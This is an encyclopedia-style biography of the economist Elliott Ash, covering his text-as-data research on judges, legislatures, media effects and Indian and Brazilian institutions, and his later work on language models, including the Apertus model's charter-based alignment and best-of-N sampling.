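# Elliott Ash, economist and legal scholar at ETH Zurich

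## Training in law and economics, and first posts, to 2018

Elliott Ash is an economist and legal scholar who studies courts, legislatures and news media through the texts they produce. As of November 2026, he is associate professor of law, economics and data science at ETH Zurich, a Swiss federal institute of technology. His best-known papers estimate how outside influences, such as a cable news channel or an economics course, change what judges and politicians do.

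### From Texas to Zurich

Ash holds a BA in economics, government and philosophy from the University of Texas at Austin, a JD (the standard American law degree) and a PhD in economics from Columbia University, and an LLM (a postgraduate law degree) in international criminal law from the University of Amsterdam, according to *Elliott Ash*, a short biography from Stanford Law School. He finished the JD in 2010 and the PhD in 2016, according to a footnote in *New Policing, New Segregation* (Fagan and Ash, 2017). He completed the LLM before the PhD.

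He then held a postdoctoral post at Princeton University's Center for the Study of Democratic Politics and an assistant professorship in economics at the University of Warwick in England. His 2017 articles list both affiliations. According to a biography from his Warwick years published by the Social Market Foundation, a London think tank, he taught political economy and public finance at the university. In 2018 he moved to ETH Zurich as an assistant professor, and he later became an associate professor.

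W. Bentley MacLeod, Suresh Naidu and Massimo Morelli supervised Ash's doctorate, according to *User:Eash*, his profile on the computational linguistics site ACL Wiki. *Elliott Ash*, his entry in the economics paper index RePEc, lists later joint work with each of them from the 2020s.

His papers with MacLeod are mostly about American state supreme courts. The first is about what motivates the judges, and a later one is about states that introduced a mandatory retirement age. According to the summary on Ash's web page, the average judge in those states became younger and the courts published more opinions, which drew more citations. The gain was much larger than the change in ages alone would predict, which suggests that the presence of older judges had lowered the performance of their younger colleagues.

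Naidu, Ash, MacLeod and Benjamin Arold studied 30,000 Canadian union contracts from 1986 to 2015. They identified the clauses that give workers rights and found that when provinces taxed labour income more heavily, bargaining shifted from wages towards rights, which are not taxed. They valued a one-standard-deviation increase in rights at about 5.7 percent of wages. Naidu and Ash also worked on a paper about economics training for federal judges and, with Christoph Goessmann, on a study of the municipal codes of 3,259 American cities. The complexity of a code rises with roughly the 0.2 power of population, so a city with ten times the people has a code about 1.6 times as complex, although population accounts for only about a fifth of the variation.

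Morelli's papers with Ash are about legislatures. In one, they and Matia Vannoni studied the American states from 1965 to 2012 and found that passing more law raised economic growth at the margin, mainly through clauses that spell out what happens under stated conditions. In another, they and Moritz Osnabrügge trained a program to recognise topics using party platforms that people had labelled, then applied it to unlabelled parliamentary speeches.

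### The tools

"Most of my work uses text as data," Ash writes in *About Elliott Ash*, a biography for the Berlin research institute RFBerlin. This means turning documents such as court opinions or speeches into numbers that a researcher can analyse statistically. For a court opinion, these can be as simple as how many words it has, how many earlier cases the judge cites, and how often later judges cite it.

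Counting alone yields only correlations, which can mislead. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Public Service* (2014), Ash and MacLeod compared judges across states and found that better-paid judges wrote fewer, longer and more heavily cited opinions. When they followed the same judge through changes in salary, most of the relationship disappeared, and only a weak gain in some kinds of citation remained. States that pay their judges well also differ from other states in other ways. Much of Ash's work depends on three methods of avoiding this problem.

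In a natural experiment, chance or an outside rule, rather than the researcher, decides who encounters something. Indian criminal courts, for instance, assign cases to judges more or less at random, so Ash and his co-authors could compare defendants whose judge shared their religion or gender with defendants whose judge did not.

To study whether Fox News makes judges harsher, Ash and Michael Poyker used the channel's position in the local television line-up as an instrumental variable, a factor that affects the outcome only by changing exposure. The position varies arbitrarily from place to place and affects how many people watch, but has no obvious direct effect on prison sentences. Data cannot prove that it affects sentences only through viewership, but can make that assumption more or less believable.

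Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in a more exposed group with the change in a less exposed group. If some states open new appeals courts, a researcher can compare the change in their supreme court judges' output with the change over the same years in states that opened none. The comparison is misleading if output in the two groups was already diverging.

### What makes a judge work hard

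The new appeals court is a real case from Ash's 2014 paper with MacLeod. A state supreme court judge has a fixed salary and almost no prospect of promotion, and usually keeps the job until retirement unless voters intervene, so it isn't obvious why a judge would put effort into an opinion. Judges may work to impress voters, or they may care about the work itself. Easing electoral pressure should make them slacken in the first case, but improve their work in the second if campaigning takes up their time. In Ash and MacLeod's model, a judge divides time between judging, outside activities such as campaigning, and leisure, and prefers cases that will shape later law.

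To test this, they assembled 1,025,461 cases from all fifty states for 1947 to 1994, along with biographies of about 1,700 judges. They dropped orders of six sentences or fewer and opinions without a named author, which left 387,905 majority opinions, about 25 per judge per year. For each judge and year, they computed how many opinions the judge wrote, how long they were, how many earlier authorities they cited and how often they were later cited. Citations from other states are perhaps the best sign of quality, because no court has to follow another state's precedents.

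The core of the analysis is one equation, here in words:

log(1 + output) = year effect + judge effect + state trend + ρ × reform + error

The year effect accounts for nationwide changes, the judge effect for each judge's constant traits, and the state trend for slow drift within a state. After these adjustments, ρ is roughly the proportional change in a judge's output after a reform. For most reforms, Ash and MacLeod compared the ten years before and after.

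When a state created an intermediate appeals court, which takes over much of the routine caseload, supreme court judges wrote fewer opinions but about as many words in total. The opinions were longer, cited more precedent and were cited more often. The judges apparently put the time they saved into their opinions rather than taking it off. An obvious alternative explanation is that the remaining cases were more important, so Ash and MacLeod looked separately at each judge's five most cited opinions in a year. These also became longer and better researched, but they were not cited more often. The evidence that judges put in more effort is therefore stronger than the evidence that this effort produced more influential law.

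Another weakness is that states did not adopt appeals courts at random, since overworked supreme courts lobbied for them. The result also depends on separating states by how much freedom their judges have to choose cases. Without that separation, the gains in research and citations are still positive but no longer statistically significant.

Six states replaced non-partisan judicial elections, where ballots carry no party labels, with uncontested yes-or-no votes on whether to keep a sitting judge. Afterwards their judges did more research, drew more citations and dissented more often. In nine states that switched to uncontested votes from partisan elections, performance fell slightly. Judges wrote less in partisan election years, and the quality of their work fell. In non-partisan election years they wrote fewer majority opinions, but the quality did not fall.

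Ash and MacLeod infer that elections take time away from judging, and that judges chosen in partisan elections care less about the work. The first inference seems safer. The second depends on comparing six states with nine others, and the slight decline in the nine disappears in the analysis that does not account for case selection.

Daniel L. Chen (2015), who later became one of Ash's most frequent co-authors, remarked in *Intrinsic Motivation in Public Service discussion* that little evidence of intrinsic motivation existed outside the laboratory. Ash and MacLeod (2015) published the paper he had discussed in the *Journal of Law and Economics*, with its main claim unchanged. They pursued judicial selection in a 2016 working paper, *Reducing Partisanship in Judicial Elections Can Improve Judge Quality*, which the *Journal of Public Economics* published in 2021.

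### Posturing in Congress

Elections might also distort the work of legislators, though in a different way. Most voters want good schools, safe streets and decent roads, yet politicians spend a lot of time on abortion and gun control. In *Elections and Divisiveness* (2017), Ash, Morelli and Van Weelden offer an explanation that does not assume anyone is irrational.

In their model, a politician has a limited amount of time, W, between 0 and 2. She divides it between an issue on which everybody agrees and one on which voters split. Her effort is a on the agreed issue and b on the divisive one, where the sign of b depends on which side she takes, and a + |b| cannot exceed W. Effort equals the probability of success, so a = 0.7 gives a 70 percent chance of changing policy on the agreed issue. Voters watch how she spends her time and then decide whether to re-elect her.

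Voters can learn which side a politician is on from her work on a divisive issue, but not from her work on an issue where every politician wants the same thing. An incumbent who wants to stay in office therefore has a reason to posture, as Ash and his co-authors call it, by working too much on the divisive issue and taking the majority's side whatever she privately thinks.

If holding office is valuable enough, every politician postures as much as she can. She puts all her time, W, into the divisive issue up to a maximum of 1, and any remainder into the agreed issue, which gets nothing when W is 1 or less. Politicians of both persuasions then behave identically, so voters learn nothing from the posturing. Even voters who like her stand on the divisive issue can end up worse off. Politicians are most tempted to posture just before an election, because majority opinion then has little time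 to change.

The US Senate offers a natural experiment on that last point. Senators serve six-year terms and a third of the seats come up every two years, so senators don't choose when they are close to an election. Ash and colleagues selected 3,000 informative three-word phrases from floor speeches given from 1973 to 2012 and scored each by how much more one party used it than the other. "Partial birth abortion" and "marriage tax penalty" score high for Republicans, and "tax cut wealthy" and "minimum wage worker" for Democrats, while "federal highway administration" scores low.

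They then compared how each of 331 senators spoke at different times before the next election. A senator's speech became 5.56 percent more divisive on average with each two-year step closer to the election, and less divisive again after re-election. The effect is statistically significant but small, at less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

It is less certain how well the score captures posturing, because it measures partisan vocabulary, and a partisan phrase may still concern something important. Some high-scoring phrases are noise, such as "Boehlert Boehner Bonilla" on the Democratic list, which is three congressmen's surnames in alphabetical order. Ash and his co-authors point out that such noise should obscure the effect rather than create it. But they left for later the question of whether senators near an election turn to less important issues, which is what makes posturing harmful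 in the theory.

The model also implies that more openness can worsen posturing under some conditions, since a politician gains more from a display that voters are likely to see. For the House of Representatives from 1991 to 2002, the team measured how closely the press covers a member by using the accidental overlap between newspaper markets and congressional districts. When they followed the same member over time, a 1 percent rise in this measure was associated with about a 0.06 percent rise in divisive speech. Comparisons between members gave smaller estimates that were not significant at the usual 5 percent level. The team considers the House result less conclusive than the Senate one.

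### Ferguson and New York

The 2017 article with Jeffrey Fagan, a law professor at Columbia, is closer to traditional legal scholarship, with a long historical argument around the statistics. It is about the "New Policing", which relies on crime statistics and strict enforcement of minor offences. Researchers had studied it mainly in big cities, but Fagan and Ash compared New York with Ferguson, Missouri, a St. Louis suburb of about 21,200 people that became a national symbol after a fatal police shooting in 2014.

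The usual justification for the New Policing is violent crime, but Ferguson had comparatively little of it: 376.7 violent crimes per 100,000 residents in 2012, against 639.3 in New York. Fagan and Ash conclude that the town must have had other motives, and they focus on money. When a resident cannot pay a ticket for a broken taillight or an expired registration, fees and interest build up and the court issues a warrant. The warrant leads to an arrest, which turns a civil matter into a criminal one. Ferguson's population had gone from 13.8 percent black in 1980 to 67.4 percent in 2010, after decades of housing discrimination in the region, and Fagan and Ash describe the system of fines and warrants as a new form of segregation.

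For Ferguson they obtained nearly all municipal court cases from 1997 to 2014 and police records from October 2012 to July 2014. Their basic regression estimates the average difference for black drivers in an outcome, such as whether a traffic stop ends in a citation, after controlling for the recorded features of the driver and the stop. They concede that if groups of drivers differ in some way that officers see but the records omit, the estimate is biased and isn't firm evidence about discrimination. Controlling for the type of offence helps, as do narrower comparisons, including one of speeding tickets, but neither is as good as random assignment. Within those limits, they report racially unequal outcomes at every stage of the process, in both the suburb and the city.

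Ash's role in the federal investigation of Ferguson is unclear. According to his Social Market Foundation biography, he gave expert witness testimony for the Justice Department's civil rights inquiry, but the footnote in the joint article names only Fagan as a consultant to the department. The department's *Investigation of the Ferguson Police Department* (2015) acknowledges help from "statistical experts" in analysing stops, searches, citations, arrests and court data, without naming them in that passage. Ash may well have been one of them, but the think tank's biography is the only direct evidence for it.

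## Measuring judges and politics from text at ETH Zurich, from 2018

ETH Zurich's governing board appointed Ash in December 2017, initially as an assistant professor. According to the ETH Board's *13 professors appointed at ETH Zurich and EPFL* (2017), he applied machine learning to large sets of legal data to study how laws, court decisions and contracts affect people and markets. He joined ETH's Center for Law and Economics, where his group does empirical research in political economy. A two-year postdoctoral position in the group, advertised on EconJobMarket in late 2025, paid 116,000 dollars.

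In its 2021 round of Starting Grants for early-career researchers, the European Research Council selected Ash's project "Tools from AI for Law and Social Science", according to its *ERC Starting Grants 2021* (2022). The project aimed to develop new measures of fairness that could help judges notice bias or political pressure in their own decisions. Switzerland had just lost its association with the EU's research programme, so winners there could take the council's money only if they moved to an eligible country. Almost all of ETH's winners stayed or came anyway, and the Swiss government paid instead, according to ETH Zurich's *Are these the last ERC grants for ETH?* (2022). ETH's eleven awards were worth about 17 million francs in total.

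According to his RFBerlin biography, Ash is also a co-editor of the *Journal of Law and Economics* and an associate editor of the *Economic Journal*, and has been a scholar in residence at New York University.

### An economics course for federal judges

In 1976 Henry Manne, an early promoter of economics in American law, started a two-week economics course for sitting federal judges. His Law and Economics Center paid for the judges to stay at a beachside hotel and invited their families. Much of the money came from corporations and pro-business foundations. The lecturers included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. By 1990, 40 percent of federal judges had attended. In *Ideas Have Consequences* (2024), Ash, Chen and Naidu examined whether the course changed the judges' decisions. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in 2026.

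The course taught judges to weigh costs and benefits. In the economic account of negligence, for example, a precaution is worth taking only if it costs less than the probability of an accident times the harm. If a $1,000 fence would remove a 1 percent chance of a $50,000 injury, it would prevent only $500 of expected harm, so leaving it out is not negligent. Similarly, the expected penalty for a crime is the penalty times the chance of getting caught, so if police catch half as many offenders, the penalty has to double to deter as much.

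A judge who accepts this might well sentence more harshly, but it wasn't obvious in advance which way the course would push criminal sentences, because many economists of the same school wanted to legalise recreational drugs. A former director of the course recalled that Friedman always started with that subject.

According to The Intercept (2018), the team obtained the attendance records from George Mason University, the center's current home, and matched them to 380,000 cases in the federal appeals (circuit) courts and 1 million sentencing decisions in the federal trial (district) courts. To measure economic reasoning in the appeals opinions, they used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. This let them compute how close the language of an opinion was to a set of core law-and-economics terms.

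The main comparison is within judges. In simplified form:

outcome = judge effect + court-and-year effect + β × attended + error

As in Ash and MacLeod's study of state courts, the judge effect absorbs each judge's constant traits, which here include the party of the appointing president. The coefficient β therefore measures how a judge's decisions changed after the course. The court-and-year effect removes changes that affected a whole court in a given year. Since courts assign cases more or less at random, attendance should not change the kind of cases a judge hears.

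This addresses the concern that conservative judges were more eager to attend, but not the timing of attendance. If a judge was already starting to favor free markets in 1983 and signed up for that reason, the judge's rulings would have changed even without the course, but the change would be attributed to it.

The admission rules are a partial answer. The organisers invited all federal judges to apply and admitted them in order of application, partly to avoid the charge that they were recruiting judges whom donors wanted to influence. This kept them from favouring sympathetic judges. The course was oversubscribed from 1977 into the late 1980s, so a newly enthusiastic judge might have to wait for a later class. The team also found little difference in outcomes before attendance, and the results held up when they controlled for the traits that predicted when a judge would attend. They concede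 that they cannot completely rule out selection in the timing.

After the course, judges used more economics language in their opinions. Circuit judges voted against regulatory agencies more often, particularly on labour and environmental issues, and district judges were more likely to impose a prison sentence. In the 2018 draft that The Intercept quoted, the shift against agencies was "sharp and sudden", which fits a two-week course better than a gradual change of mind. It is also hard to reconcile with the view that judges simply apply the law or follow their party, because neither changed with the course.

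The evidence looks weaker on sentencing than on regulation. The sentencing data begin in 1992 and the course ended in 1998, so only judges who attended between those years can appear in the data both before and after attending. The course was reliably oversubscribed only into the late 1980s, so the argument based on first-come, first-served admission is weakest for these judges.

In a 2017 draft of the paper, Ash and colleagues reported that judges who had taken the course gave sentences 20 percent, or ten months, longer after *United States v. Booker*, a 2005 Supreme Court decision, gave judges more discretion. They also found that judges exposed to colleagues who had attended picked up economics language. In a later working paper, they also reported more lenient antitrust decisions. The abstract of the published article mentions none of these results, so the ten-month figure is best treated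 as a draft estimate.

It is also unclear what persuaded the judges. Ash and his co-authors credit economics itself, as a rigorous social science. The judges' comments support this to some extent. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a liberal, wrote that the teaching was "far more intense than the Florida sun" and thanked the organisers for explaining regression analysis. But George Priest, who taught on the course regularly, recalled that Manne did not provide much balance and confined the liberal economists to safe topics. Some judges also went on to advanced courses, which Ash and his colleagues acknowledge may account for part of the effect. The estimate combines all these influences, along with the lecturers' politics and two weeks in the company of other judges, so a course that taught the same economics with different lecturers might have had a different effect.

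### A judge's attitudes from a judge's words

Judges are unlikely to fill in a questionnaire about women's place in society, so in a 2024 paper Ash, Arianna Ornaghi and Chen inferred the gender attitudes of circuit judges from the opinions the judges had written.

The method again uses word embeddings, but with a separate set for each judge:

1. Collect the opinions that one judge has written, and compute a list of numbers for each word from the words that tend to appear near it.
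2. Average the lists for male words, such as "he" and "man", and subtract the average for female words. The result is a direction running from female to male in that judge's language.
3. Do the same with words about careers and words about family, to get a direction from family to career.
4. Measure how closely the two directions line up.

The last step uses the cosine of the angle between them:

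slant = (g · c) / (|g| × |c|)

Here g is the gender direction and c is the career direction. The score ranges from −1 to 1. A score well above zero means the judge's language associates men with careers and women with family. A score near zero means the two distinctions are unrelated in the judge's writing. If each word had only two numbers, g = (1, 0) and c = (0.6, 0.8) would give a score of 0.6. Real embeddings have many more numbers per word, but the calculation is the same.

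Ash, Ornaghi and Chen compared the score with the judges' votes to test whether it was meaningful. Because cases are randomly assigned, judges with high and low scores should hear similar cases. Judges with higher scores voted more conservatively in gender-related cases, even after the team accounted for the judges' other characteristics.

Judges with more slant were also more likely to reverse a lower-court decision if a woman had made it than if a man had. They assigned fewer opinions to female judges and cited fewer opinions by women.

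The main difficulty is that judges' attitudes are not randomly assigned. Random assignment of cases makes it credible that high-scoring judges decide differently, but something else correlated with the score, such as upbringing or a wider conservative outlook, could explain the difference. Statistical controls can account only for characteristics that were recorded. The paper therefore provides better evidence that the score predicts judges' behaviour than that changing their attitudes to women would change it.

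The score may also partly reflect the language of law clerks, who draft many judicial opinions. But the judge chooses the clerks and signs the opinion, and clerks change over a judge's tenure, which should average out some of their influence.

### Five million cases in India

The 2025 study of Indian criminal courts by Ash, Chen and seven others also uses language as data, but only names. The court records covered over 5 million cases from 2010 to 2018 but did not systematically give religion or gender, so the team trained a neural network to infer both from the names of judges and defendants. They used shared last names as a rough indicator of shared caste.

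The question was whether defendants do better before a judge from their own group. It isn't enough to compare the acquittal rates of Muslim and non-Muslim judges, because one group may be more lenient with everybody. In-group bias is the extra advantage that a defendant gets from the match. Here is an invented example:

| | Muslim defendants acquitted | Other defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Muslim judges | 20% | 25% |
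| Other judges | 18% | 23% |

Muslim judges acquit Muslim defendants 2 percentage points more often than other judges do, but they also acquit non-Muslim defendants 2 points more often. The in-group bias is the difference between these two gaps, (20 − 18) − (25 − 23) = 0.

Across all cases, the real estimates were also close to zero for gender, religion and last name. The researchers call them "tight" zeros, meaning that the margin of error is small enough to rule out all but a small effect. This makes them more informative than a small study that finds no effect.

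They did find bias in some situations where identity is more prominent. Judges showed a small religious in-group bias during Ramadan, and they favoured defendants who shared their last name if the name was rare. Sharing a rare name may be a stronger sign of belonging to the same narrow community than sharing a common one. Other such situations showed no bias. Researchers who look for exceptions in several places are more likely to find one by chance, so the overall finding of no bias deserves more confidence than either exception.

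The biggest limit on the result is that the measure only compares judges with each other, so it cannot detect bias against a minority if all judges are equally harsh towards it. In the example, both groups of judges acquit Muslim defendants 5 points less often than other defendants, and the measure is still zero. It also cannot detect discrimination by the police before a case reaches court. Mistakes in reading names are a lesser problem, but they would also tend to push the estimate towards zero. The study is therefore strong evidence against widespread favouritism towards a judge's own group, but much weaker evidence on whether Indian criminal justice treats groups equally.

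### Fox News, elections and podcasts

Ash's earlier work on state supreme courts suggested that elections affect how judges work. His 2024 study with Michael Poyker, which covers almost 7 million American sentencing decisions from 2005 to 2017, suggests that elections also affect the sentences judges impose.

Judges imposed longer periods of incarceration where more people watched Fox News because of its position in the channel line-up. The effect was stronger for black defendants and for drug crimes. Ash and Poyker found it among elected judges but not appointed ones, and found that viewers were more likely to see drug crime as a serious social problem. They argue that the channel changes what voters want and that judges who need their votes respond.

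Fox News could also have changed who came before the judge, by affecting whom the police arrested, what charges prosecutors brought or what crimes people committed. Ash and Poyker tested for such changes and concluded that they were not a significant part of the effect. The comparison between elected and appointed judges is less secure. Unlike the channel's position, the way a place chooses its judges is not close to random, so places that elect them may differ in other ways that make them more responsive to cable news.

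The results are reasonably consistent with those of the Manne study, in which federal judges, who are appointed for life, changed their decisions after two weeks of lectures. Appointed judges in the Fox News study did not change theirs when the channel became more popular in their area. Perhaps direct teaching can persuade a judge, while a shift in local opinion mostly affects judges who face an election.

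Ash has used the channel's position in other studies. With Sergio Galletta, he found that Fox News exposure reduced local governments' revenue and spending. With Galletta, Philine Widmer and Clémentine Abed Meraim, he found that local newspapers moved towards the channel's slant in their own writing, rather than merely reprinting its content.

A more recent working paper examines the same question for podcasts. Joe Rogan, who hosts a very popular podcast with a mostly male audience, also commentates at Ultimate Fighting Championship events. When an event was held in a town, young men there searched for Rogan more and spent more time on his podcast. Until 2020, Rogan often spoke in favour of Bernie Sanders, and these events raised Democratic voting among young men in primaries with Sanders on the ballot. Afterwards, his commentary favoured Donald Trump, and the events raised Republican voting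 in primaries with Trump.

This reversal makes the study more convincing than an effect in one direction would. If fighting events simply made young men more conservative, they should have done so before 2021 as well. However, the sport or its other personalities may have moved to the right at about the same time as Rogan.

### Finding corruption in Brazilian budgets

Most of these papers estimate what causes a decision, but for some purposes a good prediction is enough. Brazil chose municipalities for anti-corruption audits at random, which was fair but sent many auditors to places with little to find. Ash, Galletta and Tommaso Giommoni (2025) asked whether auditors could use municipal accounts to decide where to look.

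They combined detailed budgets from 2001 to 2012 with the results of past audits and trained a gradient-boosted classifier, which builds many small decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. They tested it on municipalities kept out of the training data. In their simulations, audits guided by the predictions detected more than twice as many corrupt municipalities as the same number of random audits.

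The random audits also made the study possible. If auditors had gone only where they already suspected corruption, the program would have learned patterns that reflected their suspicions as well as signs of corruption.

But a simulation with past budgets can't show how mayors would react. Once they knew which spending patterns attracted auditors, corrupt officials could rearrange their accounts, and officials in low-risk places could feel safer. An audit agency could limit both problems by keeping some audits random. That would give up some of the gain in detection, but it would keep every official at risk of an audit and supply new data for retraining the program.

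### How to check a measure made by a machine

An audit eventually shows whether a prediction of corruption was right, but there is no comparable test for a judge's attitudes or the emotion in a speech, so researchers have to check a program's output some other way. In "Text algorithms in economics", a 2023 survey in the *Annual Review of Economics*, Ash and the economist Stephen Hansen single out validating algorithms' output as a challenge that the existing literature has not dealt with well enough. They divide most economic research with text into four tasks: measuring how similar documents are, detecting concepts, measuring how concepts relate to each other, and linking text to other data.

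The most direct check is to have people read a sample of the documents and compare their judgments with the program's. Ash and Gloria Gennaro did this in a 2022 study of emotion in Congress. They used lists of emotive and cognitive words, together with word embeddings, to place 6 million speeches from 1858 to 2014 on a scale from reason to emotion, and validated the scale against human annotations. Emotion rose in wartime and was highest on patriotic subjects, as one would expect. Such agreement with expectations is a weaker but still useful check. Emotion also increased markedly from the late 1970s.

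Gennaro and Ash later investigated whether televising debates contributed to that increase. The cable network C-SPAN began to broadcast House debates in 1979, several years before Senate debates, and emotional language increased in the House relative to the Senate. Without the human annotations, a change in vocabulary unrelated to emotion could have produced the same pattern.

Human readers are less useful for checking the gender score, because no single opinion shows how strongly a judge associates men with careers. The comparison with votes is therefore very important in that study. The Brazilian team checked their predicted measure in another way, by repeating earlier research on corruption with it in place of the audit results.

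Each check covers only part of the problem. Human readers can agree because they share a misunderstanding. A measure that predicts votes may do so because it reflects general conservatism rather than what it is meant to measure. A program that works well on one kind of document can fail on another. Ash, Morelli and Osnabrügge checked their topic classifier against a sample of parliamentary speeches labelled by hand and found that its accuracy varied substantially from topic to topic. An average accuracy figure would not have shown researchers studying one of the weaker topics that the classifier was less reliable there.

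Ash and Hansen returned to the methods in 2026 with Yabra Muvdi in a handbook chapter, "Large Language Models in Economics", which comes with a public code repository. A language model can label a speech from instructions in plain English, so producing a measure takes much less work because researchers no longer need to build a word list or train a classifier for every new concept. But a fluent answer can be wrong, and checking against a hand-labelled sample remains one of the simplest ways to measure how often.

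## Building and aligning language models, from 2022

Since 2022 Ash has also worked on building and training language models and testing them with the public. In a 2022 paper, Ash, Nianlong Gu and Richard Hahnloser trained a program to summarise long documents by picking one sentence at a time. It kept track of what it had already picked, which helped it avoid repetition, and it matched or beat much larger models.

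In a 2023 paper with Florian Dorner and four others, Ash studied fairness in programs that screen job applications or moderate online comments. A simple test is to swap "he" for "she" and see whether the program's decision changes, but a fixed list of swaps misses many cases. The team used the language model GPT-3 to write more varied pairs of sentences, asked people which pairs deserved the same treatment, and trained classifiers on the answers.

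That is a small example of alignment, which means training a model so that its answers match what people want or what a stated standard requires. Ash later became a scientific lead for human-AI alignment in the Swiss AI Initiative, a research programme led by ETH Zurich and EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne. The initiative lists Caglar Gulcehre of EPFL as the other lead. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Swiss AI Initiative*, scientific leads are responsible for progress in their area, together with the participating research groups. The programme can draw on more than 800 researchers and on Alps, a Swiss supercomputer with over 10,000 graphics processors. Ash is also core faculty at the ETH AI Center and a Fellow of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers.

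### Finding and reading case law

Ash wrote at least five papers with the computer scientist Dominik Stammbach in 2023 and 2024. Two of them used language models as annotators. In one, the models' ratings of automatically generated topics matched human ratings more closely than existing metrics did. In the other, a model identified factual claims in political speeches using three separate lines of reasoning, and the team used agreement among the three to judge how reliable each label was.

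LePaRD (2024), short for Legal Passage Retrieval Dataset, is about a routine part of legal work, finding a passage from an earlier decision that supports an argument. Stammbach, Ash, Robert Mahari and Alex Pentland collected millions of examples of American federal judges citing such passages, each with the cited passage and the text around the citation. A program has to use the surrounding text to find the passage.

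Classification, which treats every known passage as a category and picks the most likely ones, worked best. On the 10,000 most-cited passages, the best models reached a recall of 59 percent, so they missed the passage the judge chose about four times in ten. This may understate their performance somewhat, because several precedents can support the same point and only the judge's choice counted as correct. But such a classifier cannot suggest a passage outside its list, a serious drawback for a lawyer with an unusual case.

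The 59 percent figure is for 2024 models, and language models have improved greatly since. The task has become more important because many AI legal assistants now use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a document collection and give the model the passages they find before it answers. If the search misses the controlling precedent, the model may write a fluent answer based on the wrong cases.

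In another 2024 paper, Ash and Stammbach worked with Aniket Kesari, Suresh Naidu and Lena Song on a program that writes plain-language summaries of court opinions. In a survey experiment, the AI summaries helped people understand the key features of a ruling, and readers rated them higher than existing summaries by experts. The difference in ratings was largest among people with less formal education. These ratings are better evidence of readability than of accuracy, because readers can't judge whether a summary leaves out a qualification that a lawyer would consider essential.

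### Parties, candidates and voters

A chatbot asked about a contested political question may well give an answer that favors one side. In 2024, Stammbach, Ash, Gulcehre, Philine Widmer and Eunjung Cho tried to fix this by training models to represent many viewpoints, using 100,000 comments written by candidates for the Swiss national parliament. The resulting models produced more accurate statements of Swiss parties' views than commercial models such as ChatGPT did at the time. The team also proposed a method for producing balanced overviews by combining the models' statements of different viewpoints into a single summary.

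Some choices remain, such as how much space to give a party with 2 percent of the vote. A model trained on candidates' comments also learns what they tell voters, which may differ from what they would do in office. Candidates write such comments to win votes, and Ash argued in a 2017 paper with Morelli and Van Weelden that politicians near an election have reason to posture.

For the next experiment, Ash, Sergio Galletta and Giacomo Opocher built BallotBot, a chatbot with access to the official voter guide for California's referendums of November 2024. In the weeks around election day, they surveyed Californian voters three times and randomly assigned them either BallotBot or an ordinary digital voter guide to help answer questions about the ballot measures. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

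Voters with BallotBot answered in-depth questions better, were less overconfident, and engaged more with the information. Those who initially knew less also found it easier to inform themselves. The comparison group had a guide too, so these gains come more from the chatbot format than from having information.

The experiment suggests that BallotBot made voters better informed, but it found no clear effect on turnout, which was self-reported, or on which way people voted. The result on vote choice is mildly reassuring, because a chatbot that informed voters while pushing them towards one side would be a worry. However, these estimates are less precise than the near-zero effects in the Indian court study, so a small influence remains possible.

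### Apertus and the Swiss AI Charter

In September 2025 the Swiss AI Initiative released Apertus, an open language model with versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, describe training it on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from more than 1,800 languages. About 40 percent of the training text was in languages other than English. The team also published its code, data-preparation scripts and intermediate versions, while many developers release only the finished parameters. They excluded websites that had opted out of AI crawlers, including older copies of those sites.

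The technical report lists Ash as one of twelve advisors but not as a member of any working group. Two of his co-authors on other papers, Alexander Hoyle and Jingwei Ni, worked on post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant and includes alignment.

The alignment work builds on ideas from his research. The team drew on Swiss and global constitutional norms for questions that divide people morally or politically, citing the paper on Swiss candidates. They wrote a Swiss AI Charter with eleven articles, on subjects such as preventing harm, collective decision-making and keeping humans in control. The charter has no named individual author. Ash may have helped write it, since alignment is his area in the initiative, but the report doesn't establish that he did.

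The team trained Apertus on the charter in four steps:

1. They collected several answers to each controversial question, some from other models playing a range of characters and ten from Apertus itself.
2. A separate language model read the whole charter and scored each answer from 1 to 9 for how well it complied. It then compared the five best answers in pairs.
3. They converted each score into a rank: the share of Apertus's own answers that did no better.
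4. They adjusted Apertus to make highly ranked answers more likely.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues surveyed 163 Swiss residents to see whether the public agreed with the charter, and about 88 percent of them passed an attention check. Agreement averaged 97.3 percent excluding neutral answers and about 91 percent including them. The conclusion that the charter captures shared Swiss values goes too far, because hardly anyone objects to accurate answers or to preventing harm, and without a comparison group from another country the survey can't show that these values are particularly Swiss. Respondents ranked verified facts and sound reasoning first among the eleven articles, and placed collective decision-making, perhaps the most Swiss of them, among the less important.

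The article on professional boundaries had the lowest agreement, at 92.6 percent. It requires the model to give general education about law, medicine and finance but leave advice on specific cases to licensed professionals.

The charter and the paper on Swiss candidates handle political disagreement differently. The earlier models could state each party's position, whereas the charter is meant to contain principles that nearly everyone accepts, which the model then applies. People agree on broad principles partly because these leave the hard cases open, so the survey cannot show how satisfied the same people would be with Apertus's answer on immigration, for example.

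In September 2026 the team made a newer version, Apertus 1.5, available in Lumo, an AI assistant from the Swiss technology company Proton. The researchers got their first direct feedback from real-world use through Lumo, according to Anchisi (2026), in *Apertus partners with Proton’s Lumo AI assistant*.

### Keeping the best of several answers

"Variational Best-of-N Alignment" (2025), by Afra Amini, Tim Vieira, Ash and Ryan Cotterell, is about a simple way to get better answers from a language model. The model generates N answers to the same question, a program called a reward model scores each one by estimating how much people would like it, and the answer with the highest score is returned.

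Suppose a user wants an answer from the top tenth of what the model can produce. A single try has a 10 percent chance of giving one. The chance that four tries all miss is 0.9^4, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34 percent.

The same reasoning gives the probability of every possible answer. Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y in one try, and let F(y) be the probability that one try scores no higher than y. If no two answers have the same score, y is the best of N when all N tries score no higher than y and at least one of them is y itself. The probability of that is

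π_N(y) = F(y)^N − (F(y) − π(y))^N

Here is a model with only three possible answers, and N = 4:

| Answer | Probability in one try, π | F | Probability as best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5^4 = 6.25% |
| Fair | 40% | 0.9 | 0.9^4 − 0.5^4 = 59.36% |
| Good | 10% | 1 | 1 − 0.9^4 = 34.39% |

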